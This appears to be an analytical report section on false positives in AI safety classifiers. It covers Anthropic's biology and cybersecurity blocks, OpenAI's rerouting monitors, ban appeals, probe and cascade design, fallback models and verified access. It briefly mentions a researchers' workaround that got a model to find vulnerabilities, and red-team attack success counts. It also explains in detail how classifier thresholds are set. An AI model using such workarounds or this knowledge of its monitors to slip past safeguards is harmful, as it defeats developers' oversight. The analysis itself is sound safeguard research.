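All three replacements reduce fallbacks by 85%. The more precise classifier has a false-positive rate of 5.6% and misses no dual-use requests. The more permissive one has a false-positive rate of 10% and misses 40 of them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. A classifier that blocked almost at random would fail that check, but either of the other two could pass it. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate with the 85% figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a more precise classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

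A looser boundary can be justified. If blocking questions about symptoms at launch protected nobody, Anthropic should have stopped blocking them even if the classifier had become no better at telling safe questions from dangerous ones. But the 85% figure would be the same if the company had also let through requests it still meant to block.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in biology-related fallbacks, but in September it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If elementary questions had caused half of the original fallbacks, and blocks on advanced questions had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by only 42.5%. Under the same assumption about advanced questions, the total could have fallen by 80% only if elementary questions had caused about 94% of the original fallbacks.

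That is possible, because far more people ask about symptoms than about protein design. Blocks on advanced questions may also have fallen, or Anthropic may have worded one of the statements loosely. A working biologist should rely on the September version, which implies no improvement for research questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) shortened the claim to 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which could lead a drug designer to expect an improvement Anthropic had not promised.

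### Why Fable 5.1 blocks less programming work

Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. It reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. The second figure doesn't measure false positives alone, because an intervention can be correct.

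Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. If, for example, 40 of every 100 interventions by Fable 5 were on requests to find vulnerabilities, allowing those requests would leave 60. The classifier would have to drop only 20 more to reach a total reduction of 60%. Programmers who never look for vulnerabilities would then see interventions fall by a third, about half the total reduction.

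Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means those in place since July. It did not say how much the July classifier increased interventions, so programmers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 interrupts them less often than the original Fable 5 did. If the July classifier had made interventions 2.5 times as frequent, a 60% reduction would only have restored the level at launch.

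The new rule also allows much of what the July classifier was meant to stop. Amazon's researchers had used a workaround to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities, and about twelve weeks later users could ask Fable 5.1 to do this directly. They still couldn't use it to write exploits or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic's own tests in June had provided good evidence for the change by showing that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic had this evidence before the July classifier went live, which suggests that government pressure determined the timing at least as much as the danger did.

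Commercial pressure probably mattered too, because losing customers gives a developer a strong reason to act on complaints. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. They may be more likely to leave than most of Anthropic's customers, because they chose a product that makes it easy to switch models.

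Anthropic's response to complaints about data retention may make complaints about false positives harder to investigate. Many business customers objected to the 30-day retention, so Anthropic designed a system in which they store the data on their own cloud infrastructure. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. Anthropic will therefore see fewer of these customers' blocked requests and may depend more on the customers to report false positives.

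Even after these changes, Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in routine cybersecurity work. It also charges for the input when a biology classifier stops a request before the model produces any output, a policy it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At $10 per million input tokens, a scientist who submits 100,000 tokens of research papers pays about $1 for a blocked request. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops before any output are free. Anthropic charges only in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, but the charges also apply to legitimate drug design work that it restricts on purpose.

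### OpenAI's rerouting of cyber and sensitive requests

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it used automated monitors to look for suspicious cyber activity. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work while the company calibrated them.

OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests away from the new model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only an early test version of its command-line tool showed users a notice when this happened at first, although the company planned to add notices to its other apps within days. Until then, users of those apps might have noticed worse answers without knowing why, and would have had little reason to report a false positive.

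These checks applied to whole accounts. A developer wrongly flagged by the monitors could lose access to the model even for work unrelated to security, and had to join an access programme to get it back. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

That change reduces the harm to each affected user, but it could increase the number of people who complain. Suppose 1,000 developers each send 200 harmless requests a month. If an account-level check wrongly flags one developer for the month, it reroutes 200 requests, or 0.1% of the total. A request-level check with an FPR of 0.1% also reroutes about 200 requests, but it affects about 181 developers at least once. Nearly all of them have only one or two requests rerouted, instead of a month's worth, but OpenAI could still receive many more complaints.

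In September 2025, OpenAI also began routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. OpenAI later found signs of suicidal thoughts or planning in 0.05% of messages. If the router diverted only those, it would divert about 9 million messages a week at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume. This figure is only an illustration, because the real router may define sensitive conversations differently. Users may be slow to complain in public when the router diverts a harmless conversation, because they would have to share the conversation to prove the error.

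### Why complaints don't measure the error rate

The number of public complaints depends on how many people use a product, how many of them the classifier wrongly blocks, and how many of those decide to complain:

complaints = users × share wrongly blocked × share of those who complain

Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. With 18 million, 180 complaints could mean that the classifier wrongly blocked 180,000 users (1%) and one in 1,000 of them complained, or that it wrongly blocked 18,000 (0.1%) and one in 100 complained. The number of complaints alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

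The share who complain also differs between groups. Programmers who use Claude Code can file a public bug report with Anthropic, and scientists with large followings can reach journalists with a single post. The immunologist Unutmaz appears in The Register's June report, ilSoftware.it's article and NDTV Profit's July article. His complaints may be entirely justified, but all three articles describe the same person's experience. A nurse or a pupil with the same problem would probably accept the weaker model's answer.

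Some critics also have a commercial interest. Claburn interviewed the founder of a service that helps people remove safeguards from AI models, and one of the posts that NDTV Profit quotes recommends a different AI product. These critics have a reason to present isolated errors as typical, though their examples may still be true.

Complaints can fall even if the false-positive rate does not, because dissatisfied users may leave. Suppose 100 biologists each ask 100 harmless questions a month and the classifier blocks 40% of them, or 4,000 in total. If half of the biologists stop using the model, blocks fall to 2,000 and complaints may also halve. A developer who looked only at totals might conclude that the classifier had improved, even though it still blocks 40% of the remaining biologists' harmless questions.

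Complaints also give almost no information about misses. People who obtain dangerous help have good reason not to report it, and people who approve of broad blocks have no screenshot to share, so public complaints push mostly towards looser rules. Reports of misses are much rarer and come mainly from people who look for them deliberately, as Amazon's researchers did. But a single report can have a far greater effect than a complaint, as when Amazon's led to the suspension of the model for all its users. A developer who responded only to outside pressure might loosen its rules gradually after many small complaints and then tighten them suddenly after one serious report, without basing either change on how often the classifier was wrong.

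Complaints are more useful for finding particular faults. One reproducible example proves that a classifier flags a certain kind of harmless request, however rare it is. Few test designers would think to check whether "hello!" triggers a biology or cybersecurity block on one scientist's account. Famulare's report gave Anthropic a specific case to investigate and described the conditions under which it occurred.

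User complaints can also reveal that a rule is too broad, which a test against the developer's own constitution would miss. Anthropic could not learn from the complaints how often it blocked questions like the one about mitochondria, but it could see that the rule affected ordinary school-level help.

A complaint after a revision is harder to interpret. Constantin reports that when Anthropic announced the August change, one observer joked that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. If the block was real, at least one harmless question still triggered the classifier, but that doesn't show whether the 85% figure is right, because an 85% reduction would still leave many such examples.

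### How often do appeals succeed?

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals against account bans, and these figures are more systematic than complaints on social media. The company reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page by the campaign No AI Lockout, reproduces the company's appeal figures for that last period.

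| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

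Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but appeals were about three times as likely to succeed. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the bans were mistaken. Reviewers may instead have become more lenient, or one faulty detection method may have produced a large group of mistaken bans that Anthropic later reversed. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year, but that could explain only a small part of the increase.

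Blocks on Fable 5 can't explain much of the rise either. The model was available for only about three days before the end of June, and users appeal bans, not blocked requests. Someone who disagrees with a block can send feedback to Anthropic, but Anthropic's transparency report doesn't give the number of those messages or the share that turned out to be justified.

The low overall rate of successful appeals may also understate how often real users are wrongly banned. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models use thousands of fake accounts, whose owners have little reason to appeal. The 42,000 overturned bans in early 2026 are about 0.4% of all bans. If 90% of the banned accounts were fake and none of their owners won an appeal, those 42,000 would be 3.7% of the bans on real users. The true share of mistaken bans among real users could be higher still, because some wrongly banned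 people never appeal.

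## How can false positives be cut without missing more harm?

A developer can train a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests more accurately, which lowers the false-positive rate without letting more misuse through. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model doesn't change the number of errors but makes each one less serious. With verified access, a developer checks who a user is, which adds information the request doesn't contain, and then loosens the rules for that user. Anthropic's published tests give fairly good evidence for better classifiers. The case for verified access rests mostly on arithmetic, and the result depends on how few attackers pass the checks.

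### Writing down what is harmless

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues wrote for chemical weapons lists permitted topics as well as forbidden ones, and they call the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal. A language model uses that list to write harmless training questions about medications, household chemicals and schoolwork, so the classifier has to learn how these differ from questions about making a weapon. Without the permitted list, nearly all the chemistry in the training data would be harmful, and the classifier could do well in training by flagging anything about chemistry.

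Before training, another model removes refusals from the generated data. Some answers labelled as harmful may actually be refusals, and training on them could teach the classifier to flag refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples so that the training data includes the same content in many forms.

Permitted topics can also help a classifier catch more misuse. Suppose a developer accepts an FPR of 0.5%, and half of the false positives are school chemistry questions. If retraining removes those, the FPR falls to 0.25%. The developer can then lower the threshold until the FPR is back at 0.5%, and the classifier will also stop attacks that scored just below the old threshold.

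Anthropic used the same method for its August 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology rule. The method is limited because somebody has to think of a harmless category before a model can write examples of it. Users' complaints help by supplying categories that the rule writers missed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data closer to live traffic and generating examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. Using live traffic intrudes on users' privacy, however, which Sharma and colleagues avoided by collecting their harmless queries from contractors.

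A developer can also reduce false positives by forbidding less. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on biological weapons that might kill people but would probably not cause a pandemic. "We're not trying to block every single one of those misuses," he said. This policy spared many legitimate users, but it allowed the classifier to miss some lesser harms, so it did not improve accuracy.

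### Reading the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exchange classifier, which scores an answer together with its prompt, because a dangerous answer can look innocent on its own. Harmless answers can also look dangerous without their prompts. For example, a paragraph on the symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning looks more suspicious by itself than in response to a question about emergency treatment.

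The exchange classifier flagged about half as many live queries as the earlier pair of classifiers, and paid testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. Both false positives and missed harm therefore seem to have fallen. This suggests that the classifier is better, since making it merely looser or stricter would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

Neither comparison is conclusive. The two systems guarded different models, and testers found only 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one. If the systems were equally strong and the discoveries were independent, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger if we add the two later systems, which also read the answer with its question. Together, the three newer systems had eight serious weaknesses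 in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. The later systems had other improvements, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the exchange classifier.

### Training a probe to avoid false alarms

Much of the training data has one label for a whole exchange, but the classifier has to produce a score at every token. Ordinary training applies the exchange's label to every token in it. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraphs and only one later turns harmful, the shared opening counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The classifier then learns to give that opening a score of about 50%, which is a serious fault in a system that cuts off an answer as soon as a score is too high.

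For their linear probe, Cunningham and colleagues weighted the tokens unequally. If z_t is the smoothed score at token t, its weight in training is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

The sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, 3 means about 95%, and −3 about 5%.

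If a probe gives a harmless answer scores of −4, −4 and 3, the 3 is a false alarm. It receives 99.8% of the weight, so training corrects almost nothing else. In a harmful exchange with the same scores, the 3 is correct and again receives most of the weight, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score without a penalty.

The researchers set each probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then compared probes with and without this weighting. Weighting reduced the share of attacks that got through, as did averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens, and the probe that used both missed the fewest. This is good evidence of a real improvement because every probe had the same false positive rate, but it covers only attacks the researchers had already collected.

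### Combining scores that go wrong in different places

Averaging the scores of two classifiers reduces false positives if they make mistakes on different requests. The table shows by how much, assuming that each classifier's scores follow a bell curve, harmful requests score five standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones, and the threshold catches 95% of harmful requests.

| Correlation between the two scores | FPR of their average |
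|---|---|
| 1.0 (same as one classifier alone) | 0.040% |
| 0.8 | 0.014% |
| 0.4 | 0.0007% |

Real scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve so far from the average, and the true gains are probably smaller. But the table shows why a developer might prefer to add a different kind of classifier rather than another of the same kind, even if the different one is slightly less accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the chat model's internal signals instead of the text. They found that its scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one separate classifier greatly reduced the share of missed attacks at the same 0.1% refusal rate, while combining the two separate classifiers helped only a little.

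The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. More importantly for harmless users, they measured agreement between classifiers on attempted attacks, which doesn't show that the probe and the separate classifier wrongly flag different requests. If both react to the names of toxic compounds, averaging their scores won't reduce false positives for a toxicologist.

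### The two-stage system step by step

In a million exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 55,000 to a second classifier, and the system flags about 500 of those. For each escalated exchange, it computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

The examples below use an invented threshold of 2.

| Probe score | Second classifier's score | Final score | Result |
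|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Passes |
| 3 | 2 | 2.55 | Flagged |
| 6 | −2 | 2.40 | Flagged |

In the last row, the second classifier estimates the chance of harm at about 12%, but the system still flags the exchange because the probe's score makes up slightly more than half of the total. The exchange would pass only if the second classifier scored it below about −2.9.

This could affect scientists, because the probe alone flagged more harmless science than the separate classifiers did. The second classifier can correct many of those mistakes, but the weighting carries some of the probe's bias into the final score. The overall flag rate doesn't show how much.

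The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so the true-positive rates of the two stages multiply. If the probe escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier flags 96% of those, the system catches about 95% in total. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, even though it will then escalate thousands of harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

A cascade doesn't by itself produce fewer false positives than running the better classifier on everything. On live traffic, the single exchange classifier and the first two-stage system had nearly the same flag rate, and the final system had a higher one. The cascade's main advantage is that it uses less compute, but this can also benefit harmless users. When only one exchange in 18 reaches the second stage, a developer can run a larger classifier there, and in Sharma and colleagues' tests the larger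 classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions.

### What fallback saves and what it costs

When a classifier flags a biology request on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 answers it. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

The switch matters little to someone with a textbook question but may matter a great deal to a protein designer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* relays Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% normally in the field, and outside laboratories checked the results. At a success rate of 50%, a laboratory has to test about 20 designs to find ten that work, compared with 67 to 100 at the field's normal rate. The fair comparison would be with Opus 5, whose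 success rate may be well above the field's. Even so, judging by these figures, a fallback could add weeks of laboratory work for such a user.

Fallback doesn't guarantee an answer either, because the weaker model has its own safeguards and can also block the request. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger another fallback straight away, because the blocked message is still part of the conversation. Anthropic's help page advises editing that message before trying again.

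Fallback is on by default in the apps but not in the API, which suits their different kinds of use. App users can turn it off, in which case a flag pauses the conversation and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. The help page now describes this setting as working the same way across the company's apps, including Claude Code. There is a good argument for making API developers set up fallback themselves, since a company may have tested its product with only one model, and an automatic substitute could behave differently. But if a developer overlooks the setting, customers get no answer when a request is flagged.

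A developer could make fallback smoother by not telling users about it, as Anthropic first did with its limits on AI-development requests and OpenAI did for some users of GPT-5.3-Codex. The objection is that people will then trust a weaker model's answer as if the stronger one had written it. This can distort research. Suppose a scientist uses Fable 5.1 to extract data from 100 papers on bacteria and 100 on crops, and the classifier sends most of the bacteria papers to Opus 5. Any difference in quality between the two sets of data could come from the change of model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) recommends recording the exact model, the time and every fallback, which researchers can do only if the product shows when it switches models.

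Hiding a safeguard from users makes it harder for attackers to probe. But users can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the developer loses information it needs to narrow the classifier. The case for telling users is especially strong where a wrong answer could harm them, as in medicine.

Notifying users of a fallback also doesn't give them the missing capability. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. A drug designer who sees the notice knows that the better model is unavailable, but still can't use it for the work they wanted it for.

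### Why verification justifies a looser threshold

When a researcher and an attacker would send the same text, a developer can still separate them by learning more about the user. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are

odds of harm = π / (1 − π) × L

Here π is the prevalence of harmful requests among this group of users, and L is how many times as likely an attacker is to send the request as a harmless user is. With the costs of the two errors from the discussion of thresholds, the developer should block the request if

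L > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

If verification makes misuse 40 times rarer, this limit becomes about 40 times higher. The developer can then answer many requests that it would have to block if they came from the general public.

In a hypothetical case, a developer receives a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and considers missing a harmful request 100,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Everyone who sends a request applies for verification, and the checks admit the people behind 80% of the harmless requests and 2% of the harmful ones.

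| Group | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Prevalence | Block if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before verification | 999,900 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Verified users | 799,920 | 2 | 1 in 400,000 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 199,980 | 98 | about 1 in 2,000 | 0.02 |

A dual-use question that researchers and attackers are equally likely to ask has an L of 1. Before verifying users, the developer should block it for everyone. Once users can be verified, the developer should answer those who are and keep blocking the rest, even though the classifier is no better at reading the request.

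The calculation holds only if each error is equally harmful in both groups, which is doubtful. Someone able to pass as a professional biologist might do more damage with the model's help than an ordinary attacker. If a miss among verified users were five times as harmful, the limit would fall from 4 to 0.8, and the developer should go back to blocking the question. But a wrong block also harms a professional more than a casual user, which raises the limit. If both harms were five times as great, the limit would stay at 4.

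### Who can get verified access

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to chosen biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, an existing programme for selected partners, according to HLTH (2026). By September, Anthropic had two programmes for people whose work the safeguards hinder.

| | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| For | Vetted security users | Vetted life scientists |
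| Way in | Application | Invitation |
| Models | Opus and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |

A security engineer whose work keeps triggering the classifiers can apply for access, but a biologist apparently has to be invited, since IntuitionLabs describes the life sciences programme as invite-only. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic developed it in coordination with the US government. Anthropic describes the programme's safeguards as more permissive for biology work, so classifiers still apply to members, but with a different boundary between allowed and blocked requests.

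OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works on a similar principle. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying to Anthropic's cyber programme after enrolling in OpenAI's and finds the two alike. OpenAI also used its programme to restore access for developers whose accounts its monitors had flagged, which is more awkward for developers than being verified in advance. As Liu's experience shows, someone who uses models from two companies has to go through two sets of checks.

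The strong results with Mythos 5.1 in protein design show what verified scientists stand to gain. They are not evidence that verification keeps attackers out or reduces false positives for verified users. To show a reduction in false positives, a developer would have to compare how often the classifiers interrupt the same researchers before and after they are verified.

### Students and small laboratories

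Verification doesn't help harmless users who can't obtain it. A student may have no employer to confirm their work, and a small laboratory may not be prominent enough to be invited. People at large institutions are the most likely to pass, and they often have other sources of expert help.

In the table above, most of the attackers remain in the public group when verified researchers leave it, so prevalence there rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. A developer who followed the formula would then have to block even more of the remaining users' requests. The effect would be much smaller if few people applied for verification, but students could still end up worse off than before.

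A developer can reduce this harm by improving the public classifier at the same time, as Anthropic did in August 2026. That would be enough for most students, but not for a doctoral student in virology or a small company that designs drugs. Letting universities vouch for their students would widen access, but the developer would then depend on the universities' checks.

### Stolen accounts and hidden intentions

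In the example, verified users send about 800,000 requests, and only two are harmful. If each user sends 80, there are about 10,000 verified accounts. An attacker who steals one account and sends 80 harmful requests raises the prevalence of harmful requests to about 1 in 9,800, slightly higher than before verification. The looser threshold then no longer has a statistical justification.

Better forgeries have a similar effect. If the checks admitted 20% of attackers instead of 2%, prevalence among verified users would be 1 in 40,000 and the limit on L would fall to 0.4. The developer should then block the ambiguous dual-use question even for verified users. A verification programme attracts the people it is meant to exclude, so a low pass rate among attackers in the first month may not last.

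Developers can partly answer this objection by continuing to check accounts after admitting them. A sudden change of subject, location or volume can reveal a stolen account, even if each request looks normal. They can also keep blocking requests that no legitimate project would need.

A real scientist with a harmful purpose is much harder to detect. Tom's Guide reports that some of the activity behind Anthropic's account closures in 2026 came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Checking such users' qualifications would have confirmed that they were scientists, but would not have shown what their research was for. If the developer approved specific projects in advance, requests outside a project would stand out. However, researchers would have more paperwork, and the developer would have to judge scientific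 proposals.

### Privacy

Later checks require someone to keep and sometimes read what users send. Drug companies have reason to protect unpublished compounds, and hospitals must protect patients' records. A researcher may therefore have to choose between frequent false positives on the public model and closer monitoring under a verification programme.

After complaints about data retention, Anthropic designed customer-controlled storage for companies, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic planned to introduce it from autumn 2026 in Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to The Free Press Journal. The storage could make companies more willing to accept the monitoring that looser thresholds depend on, though it does not itself loosen any threshold.

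An employer whose own staff review the flags can easily notice when an employee is working on something outside their job. It is a poor judge of its own misconduct, so this arrangement protects better against a rogue employee than against a malicious organisation. It also suits large companies better than small laboratories, which may have nobody to run the storage or review the flags.
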